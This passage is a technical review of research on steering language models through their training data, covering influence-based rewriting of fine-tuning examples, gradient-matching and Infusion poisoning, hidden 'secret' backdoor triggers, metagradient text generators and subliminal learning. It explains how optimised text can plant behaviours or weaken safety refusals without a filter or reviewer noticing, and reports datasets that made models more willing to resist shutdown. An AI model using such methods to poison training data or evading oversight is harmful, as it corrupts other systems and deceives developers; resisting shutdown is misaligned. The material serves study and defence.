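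If the methods do reduce to gradient similarity, their results depend on what makes two gradients similar. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from each of five tests in seven answer formats, including true or false, multiple choice and structured data. They measured similarity on a scale where 1 means two sets of questions push the weights in the same direction and 0 means the directions are unrelated. Different tests in the same format scored about 0.4, while the same questions in different kinds of format scored about 0. The pattern held in eight models from four families, and at every stage of pretraining and post-training they examined.

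They also found it in LESS, a method that uses gradient similarity to choose fine-tuning data. When the target was a multiple-choice test, LESS picked examples with lettered answers at 3.7 times their share of the pool. An author who repeatedly revises a draft to raise its gradient similarity might therefore produce a page that resembles the test question in form but does no more to teach the model the claim. Kim and colleagues measured only fine-tuning examples with short, uniform answers, and the effect may be weaker for whole web pages.

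### Reweighting and rewriting

An influence score predicts how a model would change if an existing training text counted for slightly more or less. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* whether the same scores could also be used to find which texts are worth changing.

They studied abstention, declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, such as when AI will take over the world. For f, they used the average log-probability of suitable refusals to 300 such questions. They scored 64,000 examples from a public fine-tuning dataset with EK-FAC and selected the 1,600 with the highest scores and the 1,600 with the lowest, each 2.5% of the data. According to the formula, giving more weight to the highest-scoring examples should strengthen abstention, and giving more weight to the lowest-scoring ones should weaken it.

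For each group, the researchers either deleted the examples, doubled their weight, replaced their responses with refusals, or replaced their responses with statements of willingness to help. They left the questions unchanged when they replaced responses. After each change, they fine-tuned the same starting model again with the data in the same order. They did this for four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

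Deleting or doubling the examples had weak and inconsistent effects. Neither reliably did more than the same change to randomly chosen examples, and abstention sometimes moved opposite to the prediction. Using other weights did not produce a steady trend, nor did selecting 800 or 3,200 examples.

Rewriting worked much better. Substituting refusals made the models abstain more, and substituting statements of willingness made them abstain less. Both effects generally grew with the number of rewritten examples. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions each model declined after the researchers substituted refusals.

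| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting random examples raised the rate by 0 to 5.5 percentage points, while rewriting the selected ones raised it by 7 to 21. The choice of examples therefore mattered, even though the scores had failed to predict the effect of deleting or doubling them. Some of the gain came from the models refusing too often. In the largest model, the proportion of refusals that were appropriate fell from 77% to 68% after the researchers rewrote the lowest-scoring examples.

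A likely explanation is that the scores identified questions closely related to abstention, regardless of what their original responses taught. One low-scoring example asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the response offered a vague comparison. Doubling this example's weight reinforces the vague answer, whereas replacing the response with a refusal teaches the model to abstain. When Luo and colleagues recalculated the scores after rewriting the responses, the scores of the lowest-scoring examples changed from negative to positive.

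They also tried selecting examples by how strongly the model internally represented each question as unanswerable. Rewriting the selected examples with statements of willingness worked about as well as it did when selecting by influence scores, but rewriting them with refusals added little, probably because many already contained refusals. On the smallest model, influence scores outperformed several simpler gradient measures in the long run.

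The effects lasted within fine-tuning, which was a single pass through the data in 500 steps of 128 examples. The researchers tracked abstention during that pass. Rewriting the highest-scoring examples often had a large early effect that gradually shrank, while the effect of rewriting the lowest-scoring ones often kept growing. No further training stage followed, so the experiment doesn't show whether either effect would survive one.

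A second experiment, on refusing harmful requests, gave similar results with some exceptions. On HarmBench, a test of such refusals, the 7-billion-weight model scored 84%. Replacing the responses in the highest-scoring examples with statements of willingness lowered this to 42%, and doing the same to random examples lowered it to 63%. Deleting or doubling examples barely changed it. But on another safety test, rewriting random examples did almost exactly as much damage as rewriting the highest-scoring ones, and more than rewriting the lowest-scoring ones. A harmful response can evidently have a large effect even when it is put in a randomly chosen example.

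The failure of deletion seems to conflict with the results of Dai and colleagues, who also removed about 2.5% of the data and saw accuracy fall. Their models learned grammar from scratch, over 40 passes through one corpus. Luo and colleagues started from pretrained models, and the remaining 97.5% of the fine-tuning data may have taught much the same behaviour as the examples they deleted. Nobody has yet varied these conditions one at a time.

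### Using the scores to choose what to write

An author who wants to influence a model can use a high score to find a promising place to intervene, but the score doesn't guarantee an effect. Reposting a high-scoring page, which is the closest an outsider can come to doubling its weight in training, could have very little effect. A strongly negative score can be just as useful as a positive one, since on three of the four models the lowest-scoring examples were the better ones to fill with refusals.

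Acting on this is easiest for someone who supplies or edits fine-tuning data and can replace a response outright. Someone who publishes on the web usually can't rewrite other people's pages. The closest they could come is to publish a new page that raises the same question in a similar context and gives the preferred answer, but the original pages would stay in the corpus and compete with it. Luo and colleagues tested neither this situation nor contested answers, and they say their method suits behaviours with an obvious desired response, such as a refusal.

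The method partly carries over from one model to another, which matters to anyone using a proxy. The two OLMo models shared 41.5% of their highest-scoring examples and 49.5% of their lowest-scoring ones, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance. In the other three models, including two from different families, rewriting examples chosen with the smallest model was generally still better than rewriting random ones. But the sign of a score carried over less reliably. Between 12% and 15% of Gemma's lowest-scoring examples were among the highest-scoring for each of the other models, so a text that scores as helpful on a proxy could score as harmful on the target model.

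Luo and colleagues wrote their replacement responses from templates and used the scores only to decide where to put them. Infusion uses influence functions to edit the text itself. Metagradient methods differentiate through the training steps that influence functions leave out.

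## Editing documents so that training on them moves the model

An influence score depends on a document's content as well as the model's weights. Differentiating the score with respect to the content shows which small changes would raise it. An author can keep making such changes until the formula predicts that training on the document will move the model in a chosen direction. The document doesn't have to state the answer the author wants, so a reviewer or filter looking for that answer may find nothing wrong.

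Researchers have tried this in two ways. Gradient matching searches for text whose training gradient points in the same direction as that of a hidden target. Infusion uses the full influence formula, including the curvature of the loss, to choose small edits to existing documents.

### Gradient matching on images

Suppose an attacker wants an image classifier to label a particular photograph of an otter as a dog. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to do this without adding the otter photograph to the training data under the wrong label, which anyone checking the labels might notice. The attacker slightly alters correctly labelled photographs of dogs so that training on them pushes the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the mislabelled otter would.

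Let g<sub>t</sub> be the gradient of the loss on the otter labelled "dog", and g<sub>p</sub> the total gradient of the altered photographs. The program adjusts the pixels to minimise

1 − (g<sub>t</sub> · g<sub>p</sub>) / (‖g<sub>t</sub>‖ ‖g<sub>p</sub>‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The whole expression is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. Dividing by the gradients' lengths leaves only their directions, which are easier to match because the lengths vary greatly during training.

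Geiping and colleagues proved that if the two directions stay close enough and the steps are small enough, each step a developer takes to fit the altered data also lowers the loss on the mislabelled otter. But they optimised the photographs at only one setting of the weights, that of an already trained network, so nothing guaranteed that the directions would stay close in a new run. When they trained a new network on the altered data, however, the alignment between the directions stayed positive throughout.

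The method worked on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Altering 0.05% of them, by no more than 8 steps on a 256-step brightness scale, fooled a newly trained network 80% of the time. Preparing the images took less than four hours on one graphics processor. The researchers estimated that an earlier method, which differentiates through several training steps, would have needed more than 500 days.

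They also tested whether images optimised on one type of network would work against other types. The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with 1% of the images altered.

| Networks used to optimise the pictures | ResNet-18 fooled | MobileNet-V2 fooled | VGG11 fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Two of each type | 49% | 38% | 35% |

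An attacker who doesn't know the target model's design can therefore improve the odds by optimising on several designs at once. Geiping and colleagues also uploaded poisoned ImageNet data to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a classifier without revealing its design. The wrong label was among the classifier's top five predictions in all five runs, but its first prediction in only one.

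### From pixels to tokens

Text is made of discrete tokens, so a program can't change it gradually the way it can brighten a pixel. Trying every combination of tokens is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 10<sup>94</sup> texts of 20 tokens. The program can instead gradually adjust the tokens' embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model. It must then replace the adjusted embeddings with those of real tokens, which can undo much of the improvement.

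*Synthetic Text Generation for Training Large Language Models via Gradient Matching* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to keep the text readable. The method was designed for a harmless purpose, replacing a real fine-tuning dataset with a few synthetic examples that teach the same task. The program alternates between adjusting the examples' embeddings so that their gradient matches the real data's and replacing the embeddings with tokens that are likely to follow the preceding ones. After training on the resulting text, Phi, a small Microsoft model, classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90.0% accuracy, compared with 80.8% when the program picked the nearest tokens without regard to readability.

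The examples also worked on other models. Twenty reviews optimised on Phi gave Meta's Llama-3.2-1B an accuracy of 89.4% and OPT-1.3B 87.0%, compared with 88.4% and 88.7% for twenty real reviews chosen at random. But the synthetic reviews openly demonstrated the task, and the gradient of a classification task may be unusually easy to match. According to *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training* (2026), this gradient lies in a few directions associated with the classes, and a handful of examples can closely reproduce it. A claim about a particular kettle may be harder to encode.

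### Winter Soldier: a secret that never appears in the corpus

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) tried a harder task, teaching a model a secret response to a secret prompt when neither appeared in its training text. The prompts were 256 random tokens long, and the responses were one, five or ten random tokens. They computed the gradient that would teach a trained proxy model the response, then optimised other sequences of tokens to maximise the cosine similarity between their gradients and that one. During optimisation, each position held a probability for every token in the vocabulary instead of a single token, so the program could change the text gradually.

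They then trained new models from scratch, with different random starting weights, on 5 or 10 billion tokens that included the optimised text. The models had 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion weights. In one set of runs on the 360-million-weight model, about 150,000 of the 5 billion tokens (0.003%) were poisoned. The attack still had an effect at 0.001% in a test with one secret. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks.

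To detect the secret, the researchers gave the model the secret prompt and counted how many tokens of the response were among its most probable predictions. If the model had never trained on the planted text, a random token from its vocabulary of 49,136 would have a 20/49,136 chance, or about 0.04%, of being in the top 20. The number of matches would then follow a binomial distribution, which gives an exact p-value, the probability of getting at least that many matches by chance.

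For the 1.4-billion-weight model, four secrets with five-token responses gave a p-value of about 10<sup>−55</sup>. Finding 17 of the 20 response tokens in the top 20, for example, would give a p-value of that size. This rules out coincidence, but it doesn't show how often the model would write the response, because a token ranked twentieth may still be very improbable. Bouaziz and colleagues also give examples in which a model wrote the secret response after the secret prompt but not after other prompts.

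On the 360-million-weight model, planting the secret itself worked better than gradient matching. Gradient matching reached a p-value of 10<sup>−14</sup>, while planting random sequences that each contained one token from the prompt and one from the response gave 10<sup>−4</sup> at best. Gradient matching therefore did more than teach the model that certain tokens occur together.

The planted text also transferred between models of different sizes. For a target with 135 million weights, text optimised on proxies with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion weights gave p-values of about 8 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, 2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>−11</sup>. The researchers conclude that larger proxies produce more effective text. But this test used only four secrets with one-token responses, and the p-values are what one, two and three matches in the top ten would give. Each larger proxy therefore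 added just one match, which is weak evidence for a trend.

Bouaziz and colleagues intended the method to prove dataset ownership. A publisher would plant the optimised text in a dataset before releasing it, then give the secret prompt to a model suspected of training on that dataset. The test needs only the model's most probable tokens, which some commercial services provide. Stopping the model from repeating its training text word for word wouldn't block the secret response, because that response was never in the training text.

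The experiment shows that text can teach a behaviour it doesn't contain, and that the effect can last through a complete but short pretraining run. It is less informative about contested answers, because nothing else in the corpus teaches a different response to a random prompt. The planted text consisted of unrelated words and fragments. A quality classifier rated every sample as low quality, and the researchers say a perplexity filter would also remove them easily. The readability constraint used by Nguyen and colleagues might make such text harder to filter out, but neither team tested whether readable text can teach a behaviour it doesn't contain.

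### How Infusion calculates an edit

Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, started from documents that were already in the training data and calculated how to edit them. If an edit changes document z to z + δ, the influence of the edit is the influence of the new document minus that of the old one. For a small δ, this gives

change in weights ≈ −(1/N) × H<sup>−1</sup> [∇<sub>z</sub>∇<sub>θ</sub>L(z, θ)] δ.

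N is the number of documents and H is the Hessian, as in the ordinary influence formula. The square brackets contain a table of second derivatives, which describe how changing each part of the document would change its push on each weight. As before, f measures the wanted behaviour, and its slope converts the resulting shift in the weights into a predicted change in that behaviour.

The average of 1,000 numbers again provides a simple check. The loss on a number x is ½(x − θ)², so the push on θ is θ − x, and increasing x by 1 changes that push by −1. With a Hessian of 1, raising one of the numbers by 3 should shift the best θ by

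−(1/1,000) × 1 × (−1) × 3 = 0.003,

which is exactly how much the average rises. For a language model, Rosser and colleagues had to replace the Hessian with the damped EK-FAC approximation, so the prediction is much less reliable.

Their procedure has three steps:

1. Score the training documents and select the 100 with the most negative influence on f. According to the researchers, these are the ones whose removal would help the target most.
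2. Change each selected document step by step in the direction that raises the predicted f, while limiting the total size of the change.
3. Put the edited documents in place of the originals, continue training from a late checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model), and measure f again.

On images, choosing the most negative documents worked better than choosing random ones, the most positive ones or the last ones in the training order.

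### Infusion on images

In the main experiment, Rosser and colleagues edited 100 of 45,000 CIFAR-10 pictures to make a small network assign a chosen class to a chosen test picture. They trained the network for ten passes through the data, edited the pictures using the weights saved after the ninth pass, and repeated the tenth pass with the edited pictures. They did this for 200 test pictures and ten target classes, making 2,000 trials. The probability of the target class rose in every trial, by an average of 23 percentage points.

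The share of trials in which the network ranked the target class first rose from 10% to 37%. It started at 10% because one of the ten targets for each picture was the class the network already ranked first. The edits changed the network's answer in 547 of the other 1,800 trials, or about 30%. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. Replacing the 100 pictures with mislabelled copies of the test picture usually worked better than Infusion, but would be much easier to notice.

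Transfer between two types of network was weak. Pictures edited for a simple convolutional network had more effect on a residual network than the other way round, and the results varied greatly between pairs of classes. The target's probability often rose by 20 to 50 percentage points, but the charts show the best shifts found, not the average.

The effect also generally shrank when the researchers went back to an earlier checkpoint and trained for longer on the edited data, as one would expect of a formula that loses accuracy over many training steps. Geiping and colleagues got strong effects in networks trained from scratch, but they altered five times as large a share of the CIFAR-10 pictures, so the results don't show that the effects of gradient matching last longer than those of Infusion.

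### Infusion on ciphers and children's stories

For their first language test, Rosser and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 million weights to encrypt text by shifting each letter a given number of places along the alphabet. They edited 100 of the 30,000 training examples to make the model use a different shift from the one in the prompt. The researchers changed the embeddings directly instead of choosing new tokens. They acknowledge that an outsider couldn't do this, because published text has to consist of real tokens.

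Even with this advantage, the edits rarely overcame what the model had learned. In one case, the wrong shift gained 2.24 in log-probability relative to the correct one, more than any other wrong shift. This raised the ratio of its probability to that of the correct shift about ninefold, but the model still strongly preferred the correct answer. A ninefold increase makes no visible difference if an answer starts out a million times less probable than the correct one.

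Some wrong answers were easier to promote than others. The researchers tried every pair of shifts in a 26-letter and a 29-letter alphabet, 1,517 in all. In the 26-letter alphabet, the edits worked better when the difference between the shifts shared a factor with 26. They were less successful in the 29-letter alphabet, which has no such shared factors because 29 is prime. Models trained on this kind of arithmetic often represent numbers as positions on a circle, and the edits seem to have exploited patterns in that representation. Rosser and colleagues conclude that Infusion mainly amplifies tendencies a model already has. An author could therefore expect it to work better when the preferred answer is already plausible to the model, just as plausible false facts were the easiest to plant by ordinary fine-tuning.

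The more realistic test used TinyStories, a collection of 2.12 million short children's stories, and a model with 8 million weights. The goal was to make the model write one animal's name where it would normally write another's. For f, the researchers added up

log P(wanted animal) − log P(original animal)

over all the places in a set of test stories where the original animal's name occurred. They edited 100 stories, this time by choosing real tokens, and changed about 19 tokens in each, or roughly a tenth of the text. They then repeated the last 1,000 training steps, which covered 64,000 stories.

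In most of the 90 combinations of two different animals, f increased, and the wanted animal gained more probability than the eight animals not involved. The average increase in f was 42.3, but this is a total over many places in the stories, not the change in any one prediction. The wanted animal overtook the original in only about 0.1% of those places, so someone reading the model's stories would hardly notice a difference.

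The edits would also have been hard to guess. In one example, the program was meant to make the model write "cat" instead of "bee", yet it removed mentions of cats and added words related to bees. The new words made some sense in the story, but a person trying to promote cats would probably have done the opposite.

Rosser and colleagues give several reasons for the weak results on stories. The model was larger than the image networks, the edited documents made up a smaller share of the data, the influence estimates were less accurate, and the program had to choose whole tokens. These conditions changed together, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered most. Luo and colleagues also note that Infusion reliably changed behaviour only in image models.

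### Transfer between language models

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) provide more extensive evidence on transfer in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They searched for fine-tuning datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in an unexpected way. For example, fine-tuning on one dataset of everyday questions made a model apologise repeatedly when criticised.

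The researchers used several search methods. In one, a language model writes a description of a dataset and then generates examples from it. The researchers fine-tune a small model on the examples, measure the effect, and have the language model revise the most successful descriptions. This method needs no gradient with respect to the text, so it avoids the problem of making small changes to tokens, but every candidate requires a training run. Each dataset had only about 150 examples, and the small model, Qwen3-1.7B, took little compute to fine-tune.

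The search produced 6,575 datasets that each raised the rate of one of eight behaviours, according to a separate model not used in the search. The researchers then fine-tuned five other models on each dataset. Two were Llama models with 1 and 3 billion weights, and three were Qwen models with 4 to 14 billion. For 72% of the datasets, the behaviour became significantly more common in all five models. More than 90% of the datasets worked on the Llama models and 82% on the largest Qwen model, so switching model family was not a serious obstacle.

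Datasets with less obvious effects transferred less well. Ye and colleagues asked three language models to predict each dataset's effect from a list of eight. Of the datasets whose effects all three predicted correctly, 84% worked on all five other models, compared with 53% of those that all three got wrong. People also found the effects hard to predict. In a study of 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers correctly named an induced behaviour in 63% of cases, compared with 50% expected from random guessing.

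These results are less favourable to an outside author than the transfer rates suggest. The models trained only on the 150 examples, so no other text diluted or contradicted them. A dataset counted as transferring if the behaviour became significantly more common, even if it was still rare. Ye and colleagues describe the effects as often modest, and some disappeared when they fine-tuned the same model again.

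Some of the transfer may also have little to do with the optimised text. In the human study, 67% of the datasets made the model more likely to resist being shut down, although the researchers had optimised only an eighth of them for that. They suspect that fine-tuning made the model more willing to engage with such questions instead of giving a standard disclaimer. One could fine-tune the same five models on ordinary datasets of the same size and compare the rates to find out how much of the transfer has this cause.

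### What an outside author would need

Both gradient matching and Infusion require a proxy model. An open model can be the proxy, although the planted text may work less well on a target with a different design. Bouaziz and colleagues also assumed that the planted text's author knows the target's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. They did not test a different tokenizer, which could split the planted text differently and so change its gradient.

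Infusion also assumes that the author can edit whichever training documents the formula selects. A dataset supplier could do this, but a company with a website can edit only its own pages, which may not be the influential ones. The company could apply the formula to those pages, but the selection tests suggest that the effect would be smaller.

Hiding the message may not be worth the effort when the aim is to influence a model's answer to a contested question. Planting the secret directly worked better than gradient matching, and inserting mislabelled copies usually worked better than Infusion. The hidden methods are useful mainly when a filter or reviewer would reject the open version, and a pretraining filter would probably not reject a page that calls a kettle the safest on the market.

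Timing is a more serious problem. Rosser and colleagues trained on their edited stories for only 1,000 steps from a late checkpoint and measured the result immediately afterwards. An outsider's page could appear at any point in a much longer training run, and post-training would follow. The researchers say there is no good evidence that current versions of the attack would survive full pretraining or post-training.

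They suggest, but did not test, that an attacker could eventually extend the influence calculation to the whole training process and choose edits that would survive the later stages. The attacker would need to know or accurately guess the developer's post-training data and methods, and the predictions would have to stay accurate over many more training steps than they do now. A fully documented open model such as Olmo 3 would allow a first test.

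## Training a text generator on the target model's response to its text

Infusion's formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss. A metagradient is computed through the training run step by step, without that assumption. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) found a way to compute metagradients for models with billions of weights over thousands of training steps. Other researchers then used metagradients to reward a text generator for writing text that changes a model in a chosen way.

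### Differentiating through a training run

A document's metagradient is the rate at which the trained model's final score changes as the weight on that document's loss in training increases.

A model with a single weight, θ, shows how a metagradient differs from an influence function. θ starts at 0, and the model trains on one number x at a time with the loss w × ½(x − θ)². With a learning rate of 0.1, each gradient step adds 0.1 × w × (x − θ) to θ. The model trains on 5 and then on 0, and w applies only to the 5. The first step takes θ to 0.5w, and the second reduces it by a tenth, to 0.45w. If the score is the final θ, the metagradient is 0.45. If the model trains on 0 first, the metagradient is 0.5. An influence function gives 1.25 for either order, because it is calculated as if training continued until θ reached the average of the two numbers.

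The two measures differ much more when a lot of text follows. If 50 zeros come after the 5, the metagradient is 0.5 × 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.003, while the influence function gives about 0.1.

For a real model, a program works backwards from the final score and calculates how much each training step depended on the one before. This requires the model's earlier states, but storing every intermediate calculation would take terabytes even for a small classifier of handwritten digits. REPLAY, a program by Engstrom and colleagues, saves only some states and reruns parts of training to recover the others. For 1,024 steps split into 32 segments, their formulas give roughly 64 saved states and three times the computation of ordinary training. The rerun has to reproduce the original exactly, so the researchers must fix the order of the data and every other random choice.

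Even an exact slope can be useless if the score changes erratically as the choice varies. For this reason, Engstrom and colleagues often got infinite metagradients with standard training procedures. They adjusted the procedures until the slope changed gradually, a property they call metasmoothness. In one application, they used metagradients to poison an image classifier's training data, which lowered its accuracy from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack had lowered it only to 91%. However, these attacks aimed to reduce overall accuracy, which is easier than making a model give a particular answer.

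### Predicting the effect of removing documents

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) computed the metagradient for the weights of all training documents at once. They describe the result as the exact influence function, which EK-FAC and similar methods only approximate. Removing a document lowers its weight from 1 to 0, so the predicted effect of removing several is minus the sum of their metagradients.

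To test this, the researchers removed a random 1% of the training data, trained again and compared the real losses with the predicted ones. The rank correlation was 0.96 for a small image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a Google language model that they fine-tuned on instructions. The best earlier method reached 0.25 on the image classifier, and on Gemma the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were less accurate when the researchers removed larger shares of the data, up to 20%.

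The high correlations apply to one particular training run, repeated with the same starting weights and document order, which an outside author doesn't know. Averaging over many runs would give a more general prediction, but a metagradient takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and each new test question requires a separate one. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) addresses the need for separate computations by estimating the metagradients for many questions together.

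### The Dataset Policy Gradient

A metagradient measures how useful a text is, but an author still has to find better texts. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues gave that job to a second language model, the generator. They started with a small version of Meta's Llama 3.2 Instruct, prompted it to paraphrase Wikipedia articles, and trained it until its paraphrases had the chosen effect. Their method, the Dataset Policy Gradient, repeats four steps:

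1. The generator writes several paraphrases of each article in a batch.
2. A fresh copy of the target model trains on the paraphrases, each with a weight of 1.
3. The program scores the trained model and computes the metagradient of the score with respect to each paraphrase's weight.
4. Each metagradient becomes the reward for its paraphrase, and reinforcement learning makes the generator more likely to write the paraphrases that scored best for their article.

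The generator is trained to write text that maximises the target model's average score after the target trains on it. The score can be any differentiable function of the target model's weights, such as the loss on a chosen passage.

A simpler method would use the trained model's score as a single reward for the whole dataset. That reward would not show which of the generator's thousands of paraphrases had helped. Thrush and colleagues say this method could in principle need thousands of times as much compute as ordinary reinforcement learning on a language model.

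They also proved a theorem about why the metagradient is a suitable reward. A metagradient describes what happens when an existing text is given slightly more weight, whereas an update to the generator changes which texts it writes. Suppose an update raises the probability of one paraphrase from 1% to 1.1%. The paraphrase would then appear 10% more often, on average, in a new dataset. Giving it a weight of 1.1 in the old dataset has the same average effect on a gradient step. The two methods differ only in how much individual steps vary around that average.

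The theorem puts a limit on the error this causes. The limit falls with a lower learning rate and larger batches, and rises with the number of training steps, so the approximation should be best for short training runs with small steps. The proof assumes plain gradient descent and a bowl-shaped loss, but a language model's loss isn't bowl-shaped, and the method worked best with a different optimiser, Adam. The researchers conjecture that a similar limit holds for Adam. The theorem makes the reward plausible, but the evidence that it works comes from the experiments.

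### Drawing pictures in GPT-2's weights

The target model in the first experiment was GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its last layer is a table of weights that converts the network's internal activity into a score for each token. Thrush and colleagues chose a 21 × 21 corner of this table and a QR code of the same size. They wanted training to raise or lower each of the 441 weights, depending on the colour of the matching square in the code.

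At each of 200 steps, the generator wrote 98,304 paraphrases of Wikipedia articles, and GPT-2 trained on them in 96 batches of 1,024. After training, the researchers coloured each GPT-2 weight according to whether it had risen or fallen from its original value, and the colours formed a scannable QR code.

This shows precise control over weights, but not over what a model writes. The picture records only the direction of each change, not its size, and the researchers report no effect on GPT-2's answers. They ran the experiment only once because of its cost, and did not separately test the generator on articles it had not trained on.

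The researchers compared versions of the method on a smaller picture, the number 67 in 6 × 7 squares. They computed metagradients over 1, 8 or 96 training steps, using the same total number of paraphrases each time. They then tested every generator by training GPT-2 on its text for 96 steps. With Adam and 96-step metagradients, the first run came close, and a second run on different articles got all 42 squares right, which no other version did. Metagradients over more steps tended to give better and steadier results, although the researchers call the correlation weak.

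Generators did much worse when the metagradient was computed through plain gradient descent instead of Adam. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so a weight with tiny gradients can move about as far as one with large gradients. A metagradient computed through Adam includes this effect, even over a single step. A simple influence score leaves it out, which may explain why such scores are a poor guide to writing text for models trained with Adam.

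The paraphrases that drew the 67 remained mostly readable. But when the researchers rewarded the generator for shrinking GPT-2's output weights overall, its text became strings of unrelated words. Nothing in the reward kept the text readable, and the researchers did not run any of it through a pretraining filter.

### Teaching the generator a language and an identifier

Readers cannot easily tell why a particular paraphrase would help to draw a picture, so Thrush and colleagues tried targets for which people can recognise a good solution. The target model, now Llama 3.2 Instruct, trained for a single step, and the score was its loss on story passages in German, Spanish, French or Italian. The articles were in English, and the prompt did not mention translation.

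With Adam, the generator learned to write in the right language in all four cases. In the Spanish run, it started writing stories before it switched to Spanish. Rewarding the generator for similarity to the test passages did not reliably produce the right language. A reward from a language detector briefly produced Spanish, but the generator soon repeated the same few words.

In another test, the score was the model's loss on an arbitrary 32-character identifier. After 360 generator steps, the generator wrote the identifier, which had not appeared in any prompt or in the generator's early output. Plain gradient descent and the single reward for the whole dataset made no progress.

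When the generator was trained to make a model predict certain characters, it learned to write those characters openly in its text. A generator rewarded for promoting a kettle might likewise learn to write that the kettle is the safest, which a person could write without any metagradients. The rewards might still help to choose between wordings, but the researchers did not test this.

They tested the language generators' text on Llama 3.2 Base, a model for which they had not optimised it. They trained the model on 10 million tokens, with about 10% ordinary web text mixed in. The table shows the model's perplexity (lower is better) on held-out story passages.

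| Training text | German | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 163 | 65 | 89 |
| Ordinary web text only | 92 | 161 | 64 | 88 |
| Paraphrases from the original generator | 89 | 145 | 59 | 83 |
| Text optimised through plain gradient descent | 61 | 34 | 31 | 54 |
| Text optimised through Adam | 35 | 20 | 19 | 24 |
| Real story passages in the language | 30 | 14 | 14 | 19 |

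The benefit clearly carried over, but this was an easy test of transfer. The two models are closely related, because Meta built Llama 3.2 Instruct from the Base model, and stories in Spanish should improve almost any model's Spanish. It is less clear why the text optimised through plain gradient descent helped so much, since it was not in the right language. Its style may be the reason. None of these results shows that text optimised to draw a QR code in one model would draw it in another.

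### Dilution, competition and cost

In the picture experiments, GPT-2 trained only on the generator's text, so no other documents diluted or counteracted its effect. The researchers also knew GPT-2's exact starting weights, and each training run began from them.

A web page in a pretraining corpus is mixed with far more other text. At no more than 128 tokens each, the 98,304 paraphrases contain at most 12.6 million tokens, or about 0.0002% of the 5.9 trillion used to pretrain Olmo 3. Pretraining on the remaining tokens would also change the 441 weights that hold the QR code. Thrush and colleagues did not test whether the QR code would survive this training, or whether optimised text can outweigh text that favours a different answer.

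The compute required also rises with the length of training. If each metagradient takes as much compute as three to five training runs, the 200 generator steps used for the QR code take the compute of 600 to 1,000 runs. That is feasible when a run is 96 steps on GPT-2, but not when it is the pretraining of a commercial model. An author would have to use a much smaller proxy model or a much shorter run, and the single-step results suggest that short runs can produce weaker text.

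Someone who publishes a fine-tuning dataset for a popular open model can optimise text for its effect on the weights more easily than someone with a website. The starting weights are public, fine-tuning is short, and a user may train on the dataset alone. The publisher would still have to guess the learning rate and other settings. Research on subliminal learning shows more directly how much the effect of training text depends on the starting weights.

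### Subliminal learning

In their 2025 work on subliminal learning, Cloud, Le and colleagues tested whether a model could pass on a trait through text unrelated to that trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and then have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard every output that contains anything except numbers in the right format, and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest without giving it the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the teacher's.

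Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. In each case, the teacher and student came from the same original model. In both subliminal learning and the QR code experiment, text changes a model without describing the change. But the Dataset Policy Gradient has to search for such text, whereas a teacher produces it as a by-product of having the trait.

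### Why shared starting weights should matter

Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical explanation. As Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise it in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, if a student and teacher start with the same weights, then under suitable conditions, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's own change.

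In a toy example, a model has two weights, a and b. Its output on number sequences is a + b, and its preference for owls is a. Fine-tuning one copy, the teacher, to prefer owls raises a by 0.1, which also raises its output on numbers by 0.1. Another copy, the student, starts from the original weights and is trained to match the teacher's output on numbers. Both weights affect that output equally, so gradient descent raises each by 0.05. The student's preference for owls therefore rises by 0.05, although it trained only on numbers.

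Suppose the student instead comes from another model, in which the preference for owls is a − b. Matching the same number sequences again raises both weights by 0.05, but the two changes cancel out and the preference stays the same.

The same reasoning works with any number of weights. Let v be the small change in the teacher's weights, and J a table of how strongly each weight affects each output. The teacher's outputs change by about Jv. One gradient step to reduce the squared difference between the student's and teacher's outputs moves the student's weights by ηJ<sup>T</sup>Jv, where η is the learning rate. The dot product of the teacher's change and the student's is η‖Jv‖², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or doesn't move if the teacher's outputs haven't changed.

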